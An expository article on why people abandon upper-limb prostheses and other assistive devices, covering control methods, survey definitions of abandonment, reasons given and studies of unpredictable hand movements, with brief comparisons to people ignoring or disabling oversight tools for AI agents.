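# Why users abandon sophisticated assistive systems, and what it means for AI oversight tools

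## How arm prostheses are controlled, and what counts as abandoning one

An assistive device helps a person do something that injury, illness or disability has made difficult. Many people who receive one later stop using it, and researchers have studied this closely with artificial arms. About 41,000 people in the United States were living with a major arm amputation in 2005, according to *Upper limb prostheses*, a review by Fricano, Viva and colleagues (2026). Artificial hands range from motionless ones to motorised ones with separately driven fingers, and some people who receive the motorised kind go back to a simpler device or wear none.

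Their choices raise the more general question of when people prefer a simple tool they control directly to a more capable one they cannot predict. The question also applies to software that helps people supervise AI systems, since a supervisor can ignore such a tool or switch it off. Whether the answer for prostheses also applies to this software depends on why people give up their prostheses, which depends on how the devices work.

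### Passive, body-powered and myoelectric arms

A passive prosthesis has no motor and no cable. Most are silicone or thermoplastic, shaped to look like the missing hand, while others are simple tools for pushing, pulling or carrying. Fricano and colleagues report that about one in three amputees uses a passive device, and that in several surveys wearers of cosmetic hands rated their quality of life at least as high as myoelectric users did.

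A body-powered prosthesis is an artificial arm that the wearer controls through a harness looped around the upper body. When the wearer moves a shoulder forward or raises the upper arm, the harness pulls a cable, which runs down the arm inside a sleeve and opens or closes a hook or hand.

The cable also gives the wearer feedback. In a voluntary-closing device, pulling the cable closes the hook, and once the hook meets an object, any further pull becomes grip force. The wearer feels the grip tighten through tension in the shoulder muscles and the pressure of the harness on the skin, and can judge from the position of the shoulder how far the hook has closed. *Perception and control of low cable operation forces* (Hichert, Abbink and colleagues, 2019) uses the established name for this, extended physiological proprioception. Proprioception is the sense of where one's limbs are and how hard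 they are working. A voluntary-opening device gives less of this feedback because a spring supplies the grip, and the wearer pulls against it only to open the hook. Once the shoulder relaxes, the spring alone sets the force on the object.

This feedback takes effort. The voluntary-closing devices on the market needed 33 to 131 newtons of cable force to produce a pinch of 15 newtons, roughly the weight of a 1.5-kilogram bag. The average woman can pull up to about 38 newtons without fatigue, and the average man up to about 66. Hichert, Abbink and colleagues (2017) reported in *High Cable Forces Deteriorate Pinch Force Control in Voluntary-Closing Body-Powered Prostheses* that high tension also makes the grip harder to control.

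A myoelectric prosthesis is a motorised arm or hand that the wearer controls with electrical signals from the remaining muscles. It needs no harness and looks more like a hand than a hook does. But no cable links the fingers to the shoulder, so the wearer has to rely mostly on sight to tell what the hand is doing.

Evidence is mixed on whether the force feedback from a body-powered arm gives users better control. Engdahl, Gonzalez and colleagues (2024), in *Perspectives on the comparative benefits of body-powered and myoelectric upper limb prostheses*, reviewed their own experiments with nine users. The body-powered users made better use of force feedback. When asked to judge by force alone whether a virtual object was soft or stiff, the myoelectric users scored close to chance. But the accuracy and smoothness of people's movements did not differ consistently between the two types of arm.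 Among the three participants who owned both types, the better device varied with the person and the task.

Usage figures are mixed too. Resnik, Ekerholm and colleagues interviewed 808 American veterans for *A national study of Veterans with major upper limb amputation* (2019). Among the prosthesis users with one missing arm, 71% relied mainly on a body-powered device. In an Austrian survey, *Current rates of prosthetic usage in upper-limb amputees* (2020), 13 of the 14 users wore a myoelectric one. Neither figure reflects preference alone, because Austria's public health system pays for the prosthesis in full, whereas some American insurers cover a myoelectric arm only if a body-powered one proves insufficient. The veterans had also lost their limbs an average of 31 years before the interviews.

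### From muscle to motor

To pick up a cup with a basic myoelectric hand, a woman who has lost a hand below the elbow tries to bend back the wrist she no longer has. The muscles that used to do this are still in her forearm, and they contract. A contracting muscle produces a voltage that measures between 1 and 10 millivolts at the skin, according to *Control Methods for Transradial Prostheses Based on Remnant Muscle Activity*. Metal electrodes in the socket, the rigid shell that fits over the residual limb, detect the voltage, and an amplifier increases it. The prosthetist adjusts the amplification for each electrode so that a comfortable contraction gives a usable signal.

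A small processor then reduces the jagged signal to a single number for its strength. In the arm that Resnik, Huang and colleagues built for the trial in *Evaluation of EMG pattern recognition for upper limb prosthesis control* (2018), that number was the average size of the signal, ignoring its sign, over 50 milliseconds. The motor runs only when the number is above a threshold, either at one fixed speed or, under proportional control, faster as the contraction gets stronger.

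The threshold is needed because an electrode also picks up signals from neighbouring muscles and from slight tension that the wearer does not intend as a command. The prosthetist has to set it high enough that these signals do not move the hand, but low enough that the wearer can reach it without strain. If it is too low, the hand can make movements the wearer did not intend, called undesired activations.

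The motor drives the fingers through gears or tendons, and in a basic hand they all open together. When the woman relaxes, the hand stops and stays as it is. She moves it to the cup, tries to bend her missing wrist the other way, and the hand closes. She watches throughout, because the hand gives her no sense of touch or position, and the motor's sound and vibration give only a rough hint of how hard it is gripping. *The Reality of Myoelectric Prostheses* (Chadwell, Kenney and colleagues, 2016) describes these devices as "open loop" for the user, meaning that the user sends commands but gets very little feedback except by sight.

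A later study, *Addressing unpredictability may be the key to improving performance* (Chadwell, Kenney and colleagues, 2021), splits this chain into the wearer's skill in producing the signal, the electrodes' success in picking it up, and the speed of the device's response. The division is useful because failures at different points can look much the same from outside. The wearer may have contracted the wrong muscle, or the weight of the cup may have shifted the socket and lifted an electrode off the skin. In either case the hand does not do what she meant, and she has few ways to find out why.

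### Getting several movements out of a few muscles

In direct control, the scheme just described, one muscle signal opens the hand and another closes it. This works well for one movement and its reverse. But modern hands offer several grips and often a powered wrist, while most forearms give only two clearly separate signals, so those two signals have to control several movements.

The wearer usually switches to the next function by tensing both muscles at once, which engineers call co-contraction. *Myoelectric Control Performance of Two Degree of Freedom Hand-Wrist Prosthesis* describes a system in which both signals had to stay above their thresholds for a duration that each user chose, between 30 and 100 milliseconds. To turn the wrist and then grasp a cup, the wearer co-contracts to select the wrist, contracts one muscle to turn it, co-contracts again to return to the hand, and then opens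 and closes the hand. The same contraction that turned the wrist now moves the fingers, so the wearer has to remember which function is active.

Another trigger is a number of quick muscle twitches. Both participants in the 2018 trial by Resnik and colleagues used one, two or three twitches to choose among three grips on their own prosthetic hands. Some hands respond to how fast the muscle signal rises, so a slow contraction opens or closes the fingers and a sudden one rotates the wrist.

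Pattern recognition removes the need for the switch. It depends on the forearm muscles as a group producing a different pattern for each movement the person attempts with the missing hand, even where no single muscle gives a clean signal. Software uses the pattern to infer which movement the wearer intends. Resnik and colleagues used six electrodes. Every 50 milliseconds, the processor took the latest 200 milliseconds of signal and computed four features for each electrode: its average size, how often it crossed zero, the total length of its waveform, and how often its slope changed direction. The classifier used these 24 numbers to choose one of five options: open, close, turn the wrist one way, turn it the other, or do nothing.

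The choice follows a standard statistical rule, linear discriminant analysis. Hahne, Markovic and Farina (2017), in *User adaptation in Myoelectric Man-Machine Interfaces*, who used the same rule, set it out as a score for each movement $c$:

$$\delta_c(\varphi) = \varphi^{T}\Sigma^{-1}\mu_c - \tfrac{1}{2}\mu_c^{T}\Sigma^{-1}\mu_c + \log \pi_c$$

Here $\varphi$ is the current list of features, $\mu_c$ is the average list that the wearer produced for movement $c$ during calibration, $\Sigma$ describes how the features vary individually and together, and $\pi_c$ is the probability assumed for the movement beforehand. The controller selects the movement with the highest score. If all movements are assumed equally probable beforehand, this is the movement whose calibration average is nearest to the current features, with distances corrected for the variation described by $\Sigma$.

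The system therefore needs examples of each movement. In the 2018 trial, wearers recalibrated each time they put the arm on, holding each attempted movement twice for three seconds. They then tried the movements with the arm raised or stretched out, and recorded more examples wherever the classifier made obvious mistakes. Arm position, sweat, fatigue and slight shifts of the electrodes all change the signals, so a contraction classified as "open" at a desk may be classified as "turn" at a high shelf.

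Regression starts from the same kind of signals but makes no choice among movements. It estimates how strongly the wearer intends each movement and gives all the estimates at once. In the version that Hahne, Wilke and colleagues (2020), in *Longitudinal Case Study of Regression-Based Hand Prosthesis Control in Daily Life*, tested, the controller computed

$$\hat{y} = W^{T}x$$

where $x$ holds the signal strengths from eight electrodes and $\hat{y}$ holds two numbers, one for opening or closing the hand and one for rotating the wrist. Each output is a weighted sum of the eight inputs. The weights $W$ are those that best reproduced, by least squares, 40 seconds of recorded practice movements. A wearer can open the hand quickly while turning the wrist slowly, which a classifier allows only if its designers add combined movements as further options.

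The two methods also fail in different ways. When a signal lies halfway between "open" and "turn", a classifier picks one, and a small change in the muscles can flip its decision. A regression controller produces some of each movement, and its output shifts gradually as the wearer adjusts, which leaves more room for correction. When Hahne and colleagues added artificial noise to one electrode, it harmed both methods about equally in recorded data, but people steering a cursor live compensated for it better with regression.

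With gradual output, a stray signal can move the hand and the wrist at once, so the 2020 version needed thresholds too. After its one user found the arm too sensitive at home, the engineers raised every threshold by 75%.

### Never using, abandoning, passive wear and switching

Surveys use "rejection" and "abandonment" loosely, and either word can cover quite different outcomes. Some people never use a prosthesis. Abandonment, or secondary rejection, means using a device and then stopping. Passive wear means continuing to wear a device without using its active functions, so that a costly motorised hand serves as a cosmetic one. Switching means giving up one device for another, whether from a motorised hand to a hook or the reverse. Someone who switches has abandoned a device but still uses a prosthesis.

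Resnik and colleagues asked about several of these separately in their survey of veterans. The 776 respondents with one missing arm answered as follows.

| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Uses a prosthesis now | 60.0% |
| Has used one but does not now | 33.0% |
| Has never used one | 6.8% |
| Has at some time stopped using a prosthesis | 49.9% |

The rejection rate for the same group is thus 33% if it counts former users, 40% if it counts all current non-users, and 50% if it counts everyone who ever gave up a device. While 379 people had stopped using a prosthesis at some time, only 254 were former users with no prosthesis now, so more than a hundred must have given up one device and carried on with another, or gone back to the old one.

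The survey's abandonment figures also can't be used to compare device types directly, because they are percentages of all respondents, including people who had never owned the type in question. Of all respondents, 36.4% had given up a body-powered arm and 17.8% a myoelectric one, but more veterans had owned a body-powered arm, so the figures don't show that people abandon the simpler device twice as often.

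The definition matters even more in small samples. The Austrian survey reported a rejection rate of 44%, meaning that 11 of 25 respondents were not using a prosthesis when they answered. Only five of the 11 said they had used one and stopped, four of them within a month. Another had never received a device. Counting only the five who reported stopping would give a rate of 20%.

Measured abandonment rates also depend on where researchers find participants. A clinic that surveys its own patients will miss those who gave up their prostheses and stopped coming. *Current rates of prosthetic usage in upper-limb amputees* used an insurer's records for that reason, though only 37% of the people contacted replied.

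The timing of a survey can also hide switching between devices. The O&P EDGE's *Prosthesis rejection among vets centers on device*, a trade-press summary of a one-year follow-up of veterans, reported that overall prosthesis use stayed stable while about 24% of respondents changed the type of hook or hand they mainly used.

Passive wear is the hardest outcome to count because asking people how many hours they wear a prosthesis doesn't reveal how much they use it. In *Upper limb activity in myoelectric prosthesis users*, Chadwell, Kenney and colleagues (2018) put motion sensors on both wrists of 20 users for a week. Wearing time ranged from under 3 hours to 107 hours, with a median of 46. While the prosthesis was on, the typical user's intact arm accounted for about 80% of their arm movement, compared with 51% for the dominant arm of people with two hands. Longer wear was not associated with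 more balanced arm use, and the person with the most balanced movement wore the prosthesis for only 41 hours. The sensors record movement of the whole arm, so they cannot distinguish grasping a jar from steadying it.

A fall in wearing time does not necessarily mean dissatisfaction with the controls, either. The only participant in the 2020 regression study wore the experimental arm five to seven hours a day at peak use and one to four hours a day in the second month, although he said he was very satisfied with how it responded. He preferred his own myoelectric hand for its look and more comfortable socket. During the study, he had his prosthetist remove wrist rotation from that hand because he disliked how the rotation was controlled. A survey would count him as a satisfied user of two myoelectric devices and miss that he had abandoned a function.

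### Oversight tools for AI

An oversight tool is software that helps a person see, judge, correct or stop what an AI system does. Some of these tools oversee AI agents, which carry out tasks by taking actions on a computer. An approval request asks a person to allow or refuse an action, such as deleting a folder, before the agent takes it. A monitor is a program that checks the agent's actions and flags suspicious ones, such as an attempt to copy passwords to an outside server, for a person to look into. The distinctions from prosthetics apply to both. A programmer who turns approval requests off after a week has abandoned them. One who leaves them on but clicks "allow" without reading resembles the passive wearer, and a count of active installations would include that programmer as a user. The comparison is loose in one respect, because a hand worn only for its looks still does its wearer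 some good, while an approval given without thought gives no protection.

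## How often devices are abandoned, and the reasons users give

The most widely quoted averages show that adults reject motorised arms about as often as simpler ones. They come from a review of about 200 articles from 1980 to early 2006, 40 of which gave a rejection rate. On average, 26% of adults had rejected a body-powered arm and 23% an electric one. *Perceptions of satisfaction, usability and desirability of the DEKA Arm*, a study of an advanced motorised arm, cites these figures as the state of knowledge. Children rejected both types more often, at 45% for body-powered arms and 35% for electric ones. Neither pair of figures shows people leaving electric arms for simpler ones. The averages are rough, because the 40 studies sampled very different people and their rates varied widely.

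Studies differ on whether people abandon body-powered or myoelectric prostheses more often. Resnik and colleagues cite an analysis in which people rejected 50% of body-powered hooks and 39% of myoelectric hands. *The Technological and Psychological Aspects of Upper Limb Prostheses Abandonment* (2025), a narrative review, mentions studies in which 80% to 87% of people rejected body-powered arms that ended in a hand instead of a hook. By contrast, in an older clinical series of 44 patients who had all had a myoelectric arm for more than two years, half gave it up completely, while only 13 of the 40 who also had a conventional arm gave that one up. This comparison is fairer than most, since nearly everyone had both devices to choose from. But the patients who used the myoelectric arm least mostly did heavy lifting or repetitive manual work, or had workers' compensation claims, so the result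 partly reflects their jobs.

Rates also depend on how researchers find people and whom they count. In a questionnaire study of 224 Norwegian adults with major arm amputations, drawn from the whole population, 4.5% had never worn a prosthesis and 13.4% had stopped wearing one. The Austrian figure comparable to that 13.4% is the 20% who had used a prosthesis and stopped, not the 44% rate.

It is hard to tell whether abandonment has fallen as the technology has improved. *Current rates of prosthetic usage in upper-limb amputees* compared people who lost an arm before 2006 with people who lost one later and found no difference in acceptance (p = 0.939). Other researchers often repeat this result, but it is weak evidence about technology. Only 25 people answered, and they were grouped by year of amputation, so someone who lost an arm in 1998 and received a modern hand in 2012 would count in the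 early group.

*The Technological and Psychological Aspects of Upper Limb Prostheses Abandonment* concludes that abandonment rates have hardly changed in 20 years, and Fricano and colleagues take a similar view. But neither review adds its own count, and Fricano and colleagues' wording on this point closely follows the Austrian paper's.

There is some evidence that abandonment has declined among American veterans. In a national survey, 30% of 47 Vietnam veterans had completely abandoned arm prostheses, compared with 22% of 50 veterans of Iraq and Afghanistan, who were also more likely to have a myoelectric arm. *Perceptions of satisfaction, usability and desirability of the DEKA Arm* attributes the improvement to advances in care and technology. But the gap is only about four people in a group of 50, and the younger veterans had had far fewer years in which to abandon their prostheses.

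### What the veterans stopped using

The largest dataset on reasons comes from Resnik and colleagues' survey of 808 veterans. Interviewers asked each person whether they had ever stopped using a prosthesis, which types they had given up, and all the reasons that applied. The table compares the answers of people missing one arm with what the same group was using at the time. The last two rows are ratios of the numbers above them.

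| | Body-powered | Myoelectric |
|---|---|---|
| Had stopped using one | 276 | 135 |
| Use one as their main device | 326 | 96 |
| Use one as a second device | 74 | 63 |
| Stopped, per 100 main users | 85 | 141 |
| Stopped, per 100 main or second users | 69 | 85 |

Resnik and colleagues found that more people had given up a myoelectric arm than relied on one, while more people relied on a body-powered arm than had given one up. This suggests that a larger share of users give up myoelectric arms. These counts don't give abandonment rates, because the paper does not report how many people had ever owned each type.

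The number of current main users is a poor substitute. It leaves out people who keep an arm as a spare, and myoelectric arms are spares far more often than body-powered ones. Counting spares shrinks the gap considerably, as the last row shows. The groups also overlap, since a man who gave up one myoelectric arm and now wears a newer one is counted both among those who stopped and among current users. Finally, many of these veterans had decades in which to give up a body-powered arm but never had a myoelectric one. About four in ten lost their arm in the 1960s or 1970s, and earlier research found that only 8% of Vietnam veterans who lost one arm in combat had ever received a myoelectric device.

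The figures also don't record what people used next. The 358 people who named what they had given up listed 437 device types between them, including hybrids, which combine a cable-driven part with a motorised one, so more than 50 people must have given up at least two types. Those people, at least, did not simply exchange a complicated device for an easy one.

People seem to give up a prosthesis gradually. The interviewers called back a year later and reached 585 of the 808 people. According to The O&P EDGE, those who had stopped using their prosthesis by then had already been less satisfied at the first interview and had worn the arm less often or for fewer hours. Low use is thus an early sign of abandonment, but it could also be a cause, since people who seldom wear an arm get little practice with it.

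### Broken, unreliable and too much fuss

Users' reasons for stopping differ more between device types than the average abandonment rates do. In the veterans' survey, 50.0% of those who had given up a myoelectric arm said it was broken or unreliable, compared with 38.0% for hybrid arms and 30.1% for body-powered arms. People who had given up a myoelectric or hybrid arm were also more likely to complain of too much fuss, lack of function, and weight or fatigue. Across all types, the most common complaints were lack of function, fuss, poor fit or comfort, and weight.

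Repair records give some support to the complaint about reliability. *A review of utilities and costs of treating upper extremity amputations* followed 28 Canadian patients for up to five years. Among those with below-elbow amputations, myoelectric arms needed 1.39 repairs a year and body-powered arms 0.78, although the two types did not differ significantly across all patients. *Differences in myoelectric and body-powered upper-limb prostheses* (2015), a systematic review of 31 publications, also found that body-powered arms were more durable and needed less maintenance and adjustment. It found that myoelectric arms looked better, were associated with less phantom-limb pain and were better accepted for light work, but that neither type had a general advantage.

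But "broken or unreliable" covers faults the wearer can see and understand, such as a flat battery, a torn glove or a snapped cable, as well as a hand that opens when the wearer meant it to turn, a fault that would make someone distrust the device. The veterans' answers can't be used to separate these cases, though laboratory measurements of unreliable response can. At most, half of the people who gave up a myoelectric arm named a reason that may include unpredictable behaviour.

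Many people put up with some unintended movement in a prosthesis they otherwise like. Interviewers asked current users whether their prosthesis sometimes moved when they did not intend it to. On a scale from 1 (strongly agree) to 4 (strongly disagree), people with one missing arm gave an average answer of 2.5, the midpoint. The same people rated their overall satisfaction at 4.0 out of 5. These averages cover all device types, and most of the users had body-powered arms, so they don't show how often myoelectric arms move unintentionally.

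The reasons people give also depend on memory and on what they had hoped for. Some veterans were explaining a decision made decades earlier by choosing from the researchers' list of reasons. *The Technological and Psychological Aspects of Upper Limb Prostheses Abandonment* traces how complaints have changed since a first study in 1996. Weight has remained a complaint, while appearance and difficulty of use now come up less often and disappointed expectations of the technology more often. The review points out that advertising presents myoelectric hands as restoring what a person has lost, so their buyers expect more than buyers of hooks and can be more disappointed. A person who expected a replacement hand may report "lack of function" in a device that works as designed.

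### Explanations that have little to do with control

A motorised arm differs from a hook in weight, price, required training and how the wearer controls it. Someone may go back to the hook for any of these reasons, several of which are unrelated to predictability.

Comfort and weight come up in nearly every study. *Comfort and function remain key factors in upper limb prosthetic abandonment* (Smail, Neal and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 123 articles on why people give up arm prostheses and identified comfort and function as the main factors. *Redefining Prosthetic Needs* (Caldas, Matos and colleagues, 2026) drew on 31 studies with 4,885 participants and found that discomfort, weight, control and reliability were closely tied to one another and to the wearer's confidence. In the Austrian survey, 14 of 23 people complained about comfort and 12 about weight.

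*A User-Driven Approach to Prosthetic Upper Limb Development in Korea* suggests that people also have trouble with prostheses that lack motors, and sometimes stop using them. Cosmetic prostheses made up 71% of the types its survey respondents had worn, and electronic ones 3%. Weight was still the most common obstacle to use, at 24%, ahead of dissatisfaction with function at 19%, and 10.9% of respondents had used a prosthesis and stopped.

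Cost affects who gets a device and who can keep it working. *Myoelectric and Microprocessor-Enabled Prostheses*, a Canadian review of research up to July 2025, puts the average first-year cost at more than 35,000 Canadian dollars for a myoelectric arm and about 15,000 for a body-powered one. None of the three studies it found comparing the two types showed a myoelectric advantage in physical function, quality of life or satisfaction. The three were probably too small to detect a modest benefit, and most of their participants were white male American veterans. In a separate study of 727 American amputees, up to a quarter of those who had never used a prosthesis or had given one up said they could not afford the device or its repair.

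The level of the amputation strongly affects how often people reject a prosthesis. Resnik and colleagues cite an earlier study in which the rejection rate was 6% among people with amputations below the elbow, 57% above the elbow and 60% at the shoulder. A higher amputation leaves more joints to replace and less of the arm to carry and control the device. *Prosthesis usability experience is associated with extent of upper limb prosthesis adoption*, a survey of 402 current users, also found less adoption among people with higher amputations. Comparing rejection rates between two device types is therefore misleading unless the two groups of users had amputations at similar levels.

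Women stop using prostheses more often than men. *A National Survey of Prosthesis Use in Veterans* (2020) found that they were also less likely to have ever used one, with about a quarter of men's odds after adjustment for other differences. The estimate is imprecise because only 21 of the 808 respondents were women. The women were also much less likely to have had training, and they used cosmetic arms more often and body-powered arms less often. The devices may explain part of the difference, since many body-powered arms require more pull than the average woman can sustain without tiring, as the cable-force measurements in the previous section showed.

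Some people have little need for a second hand. Among the veterans, 91% of those who had lost both arms used a prosthesis, and 76% of these users wore it for at least eight hours a day. Of those who had lost one arm, 60% used a prosthesis, and 52% of these users wore it for that long. In the Norwegian study, people who had never worn a prosthesis mainly said that they did not need one, or that the available devices did not meet their needs. Caldas and colleagues report that many people born without a hand manage well without a prosthesis. They also describe people who wore a cosmetic hand after an amputation and stopped once they and those around them had got used to the change, so the device may have served its purpose.

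### Late fitting and missing training

Toda (2026), a Japanese rehabilitation surgeon, argues in *Beyond the Device* that acceptance now depends less on hardware than on how early patients get a prosthesis, how well the clinic trains them, and whether they have a say in choosing it. Toda draws on stroke research. A patient whose weakened arm fails at first, while the good arm succeeds, learns to stop using the weak one even after it recovers. Similarly, each time a new prosthesis is slow and awkward and the intact hand does the job faster, the wearer has a little more reason to leave the device at home.

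In a survey of 191 people recruited through support groups and rehabilitation hospitals, those who received a prosthesis within six months of an amputation, or within two years of birth if they were born without the limb, were 16 times more likely to continue using one. Timing was the strongest predictor in the researchers' statistical models. But people who are keen on a prosthesis, have good insurance or have simpler injuries probably also get one sooner, and a survey can't separate those advantages from the effect of timing. The models also identified only about 61% of the people who had rejected their prosthesis, so they left out much of what makes people stop.

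On training, Toda cites the Austrian survey, in which all the respondents who had received no training were non-users, but acknowledges that this group was tiny. The much larger American survey suggests that training doesn't fully explain abandonment, because a third of current users with one missing arm had received no training on the prosthesis they were using. Resnik and colleagues had not yet examined whether training reduces abandonment.

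Toda also claims that engineering "is no longer the binding constraint on adoption", which goes further than the evidence allows. The claim rests heavily on the Austrian comparison of people who lost an arm before and after 2006, which provides little evidence about newer devices. It is hard to reconcile with the complaints of a broken or unreliable arm from half of the people who abandoned myoelectric devices, since early fitting won't stop an electrode from slipping. The two explanations can work together, because an unreliable hand gives a new wearer more of the early failures that, in Toda's account, teach people to manage without it.

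### Whom the surveys miss

Surveys of a clinic's current patients underestimate how often people abandon prostheses, because only people who still wear one need to return to have the socket adjusted or worn parts replaced. Recruiting from a manufacturer's repair records has the same effect.

The veterans' survey suggests how many people this could leave out. Resnik and colleagues found participants through diagnosis and procedure codes in Department of Veterans Affairs records, which cover people who went there for any kind of care. Of the respondents missing one arm, 37% had never been to one of the department's amputation clinics, so a survey that recruited only at those clinics would have missed them.

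Better sampling does not remove the problem. Fewer than half of the eligible veterans took part, and participants were slightly younger and had used the department's services more recently than non-participants. Veterans who had stopped using its health care altogether could not appear in the sample. Bias can also inflate abandonment rates, since people with a grievance about a device may be more willing to talk about it. Undercounting doesn't explain every difference between studies. Researchers in the Norwegian study searched the whole population and still found less abandonment than many smaller samples did.

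Non-response makes abandonment rates uncertain even when researchers know exactly who received a device. In *Results of hearing aids use dispensed by a publicly-funded health service*, a Brazilian team selected 376 people to assess a year after they received hearing aids, and 200 came. Of those, 26 (13%) were using no hearing aid. The rate among all 376 would be 7% if everyone who stayed away was still using theirs, and 54% if they had all stopped. Neither extreme is likely, but the data are consistent with any rate in between.

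Petrie, Carmien and Lewis (2018), in *Assistive technology abandonment*, propose recording device use as it happens. They built two phone apps, one that sends questions to users of wheelchairs, walkers and prostheses seven times a day and another that lets them report a problem with the device when it occurs. The apps would record users' reasons when they become frustrated instead of years later, but people may stop using an app that interrupts them seven times a day.

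### Hearing aids, mobility aids and other devices

Many other assistive devices also end up unused. Hearing aids have the most figures, with estimates of abandonment ranging from 13% to 78%. In an American study of 1,629 people aged 48 to 95, cited in *A health policy for hearing impairment in older Australians*, 29% of those who had a hearing aid no longer used it. *Factors Impacting the Use or Rejection of Hearing Aids*, a meta-analysis, gives 38% but rates the underlying evidence as low quality. Petrie and colleagues mention a reported rate of 78%. *Results of hearing aids use dispensed by a publicly-funded health service* also records why 47 of its participants had stopped using one or both aids. Twelve blamed uncomfortable sound, seven had trouble handling the device, six felt little benefit, and five had a faulty aid.

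Estimates for mobility aids and household equipment agree more often. *The use of evidence-based guidance to enable reliable and accurate measurements* puts the usual abandonment rate at about 30% within a year of delivery. The rate still depends on the definition of abandonment and the length of follow-up. *From abandonment to adoption*, an article on technology for people with low vision, counts switching to a different kind of device as abandonment, such as trading a magnifying glass for a phone app. It reports that people had given up only 17% of the magnifiers, filters and similar aids from one clinic, but after just three months.

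People also stop using devices because they recover. For *Nonuse and Nonpurchase of Assistive Devices After Stroke*, researchers interviewed ten stroke survivors. Nine had used a standing frame during inpatient rehabilitation, and none of them used one after going home. Some no longer needed it, some found it too expensive or too bulky for the house, and one still needed it but could not get one. Counting unused devices would not distinguish between these cases.

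The most useful evidence on predictors is an American survey of 227 adults with various disabilities, who had completely abandoned 29.3% of their devices. They abandoned mobility aids more often than other kinds, and were most likely to stop using a device in the first year or after more than five years. Four things predicted abandonment: a change in the user's needs, poor performance, failure to consider the user's opinion when choosing the device, and ease of getting it. People who get a device easily may never have had to decide whether they wanted it. Much the same happens when an employer installs an AI oversight tool on every computer, because staff get it without effort and often have no say in the choice.

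## Predictability: unexpected movements and the user's model of the device

In a 2021 study, Chadwell and colleagues tested 20 people to find out how often a prosthetic hand moves without a command and whether this is what makes it hard to use. The veterans' complaints about unreliable arms do not show either. All 20 were missing a hand and part of the forearm, and each brought their own clinically prescribed motorised hand, which had a single grip. On average, they had received their first myoelectric prosthesis 20 years earlier.

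The team tested all three links in the control chain, from the wearer's muscle signal to the hand's response, and compared the results with how well the same people handled an object in the laboratory and how much they used the prosthesis at home.

### Movements nobody asked for

To provoke undesired activations, the researchers asked each person to move the arm between 45 degrees above the horizontal and 45 degrees below it, without opening or closing the hand. Each person did this 24 times with an elastic bandage holding electrodes tightly against the best position on the forearm, and 24 times wearing their own prosthesis, whose electrodes sit in the socket. For half of the socket trials, the researchers strapped a 500-gram weight to the hand to imitate carrying something.

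With bandaged electrodes, the hand made 11 undesired movements in 480 arm movements (2.3%). With the electrodes in the socket, it made 56 in 480 (11.7%). In 29 of those 56 cases the hand opened, which would drop whatever it was holding. The number of undesired movements varied widely between people. Two people accounted for seven of the 11 with bandaged electrodes. Over each person's 48 arm movements, four people had no undesired movements, the median was between two and three, and one person had 16.

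The increase probably occurs because the socket shifts under load and disturbs the electrodes, as Chadwell and colleagues had described in an earlier paper. Muscles that tense to hold up a heavy prosthesis can also push the signal over the threshold, which may explain part of the increase, since in the bandaged condition the prosthesis lay on a table and the arm did not carry it.

The rate also depends heavily on the people and the movements. In a thesis by Monk, which Chadwell and colleagues cite, six people made similar movements with three designs of socket. The hand moved when the user did not intend it to in 65% to 75% of movements with a socket and in 30% with a bandage. Both studies found more undesired activations with a socket, but neither study's figures are a general rate for myoelectric hands.

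Prosthetic hands also failed to move when they should have. Participants had to open or close the hand as soon as a light came on, with the arm pointing up or down. They succeeded in 769 of 800 attempts with bandaged electrodes and 693 of 800 with their own socket. The failures include both human and technical errors, which look the same to an observer. One person could close the hand with the arm pointing down only by pressing the socket against the arm with the other hand.

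### Unwanted movement, muscle skill and delay

The laboratory task was to pick up a 350-gram cylinder, turn it on its side and slide it into a clear tube, ten times. Eighteen of the 20 people scored at least 7.5 out of 10. The other two scored 3.5 or less, and both had trouble because the hand opened unexpectedly while they were turning the cylinder.

The team compared people's scores using Kendall's tau, which measures how far two rankings agree. It runs from 1, when the rankings are identical, to −1, when one is the reverse of the other. Tau was 0.631 between the number of undesired activations and the time taken for the task. Ignoring ties, this means that in about four out of five pairs of participants, the person with more undesired activations was also slower. People with more undesired activations also tended to be less successful (tau was −0.504), move less consistently from one attempt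 to the next, and spend more time looking at the prosthetic hand.

Muscle skill was mostly unrelated to performance. The researchers measured how steadily each person could hold a signal inside a narrow band for three seconds, and found no correlation with any performance measure. They also had people steer a car past obstacles in a computer game by tensing a muscle. Those who steered better with the muscle that opens the hand were slower with the cylinder, the opposite of what the team expected.

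Chadwell and colleagues call this analysis exploratory and did not correct for multiple comparisons. They calculated 70 correlations between undesired activations and performance on the cylinder task alone. If none of these relationships were real, three or four would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance. Nineteen passed, which is hard to attribute to chance, even though many of the 70 overlap because they count the same activations in different groupings. The weaker correlations are less trustworthy. The team also calculated that reliably detecting a tau of 0.3 would take 40 people, so a study of 20 could miss a modest effect of muscle skill.

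The researchers triggered the electrodes of 14 prostheses electrically and timed the response. Most movements began after about 110 milliseconds, but a fully closed hand took 240 milliseconds to start opening. Longer delays went with shorter task times and more time spent looking ahead to the target, although the researchers had expected people with faster hands to do better. They suggest that a longer delay may reduce undesired activations, which could happen if a slower hand ignores brief false signals. If so, the delay helps by making the hand more predictable. But the researchers didn't vary the delay experimentally, so some other difference between the devices or their owners could be responsible.

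An experiment by Saunders and Vijayakumar, which Chadwell and colleagues summarise, provides better evidence that unpredictability itself impairs control. Participants controlled grip force well with a fast, consistent prosthetic hand, even without feedback from it. Their control got worse when the experimenters added random delays to the hand's responses. Because the experimenters introduced the unpredictability themselves, it could not simply reflect who had a poorly fitting socket.

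### Poor control does not settle whether people keep the device

In their 2018 paper on the same 20 people, Chadwell and colleagues found no relationship between how well people controlled their prosthetic hand and how much they wore it. We would expect one if unpredictable hands drove people away. Hours of wear, recorded by sensors over a week, had a tau of 0.000 with the time taken for the cylinder task and 0.047 with success on it. None of the laboratory measures correlated significantly with how evenly people used their two arms, either. The time since a person had first been given a myoelectric prosthesis did correlate with more balanced arm use.

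In the 2021 analysis, people whose sockets caused more unwanted closing tended to wear the prosthesis more (tau = 0.404). Chadwell and colleagues suggest that other benefits, such as appearance, may influence wear. Long hours of wear might also loosen the socket and so cause more unwanted closing, but the team did not test this.

These results don't show that unpredictability is harmless. As in surveys of clinic patients, people who had given up their prosthesis were unlikely to take part, and those who did take part may mind unexpected movements least. The cylinder task is also a narrow test of a hand's usefulness.

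The evidence therefore links unpredictability to poor control more firmly than to abandonment. Establishing a link to abandonment would require a study that follows people from their first fitting and records how often the hand moves when the user didn't intend it to, and who stops using it. Such a study could not rely on diaries, because six of the 20 people in the 2018 study did not keep a complete one, and one of the other 14 reported 52.6 more hours of wear in a week than the sensors recorded.

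### What an error rate means over a day

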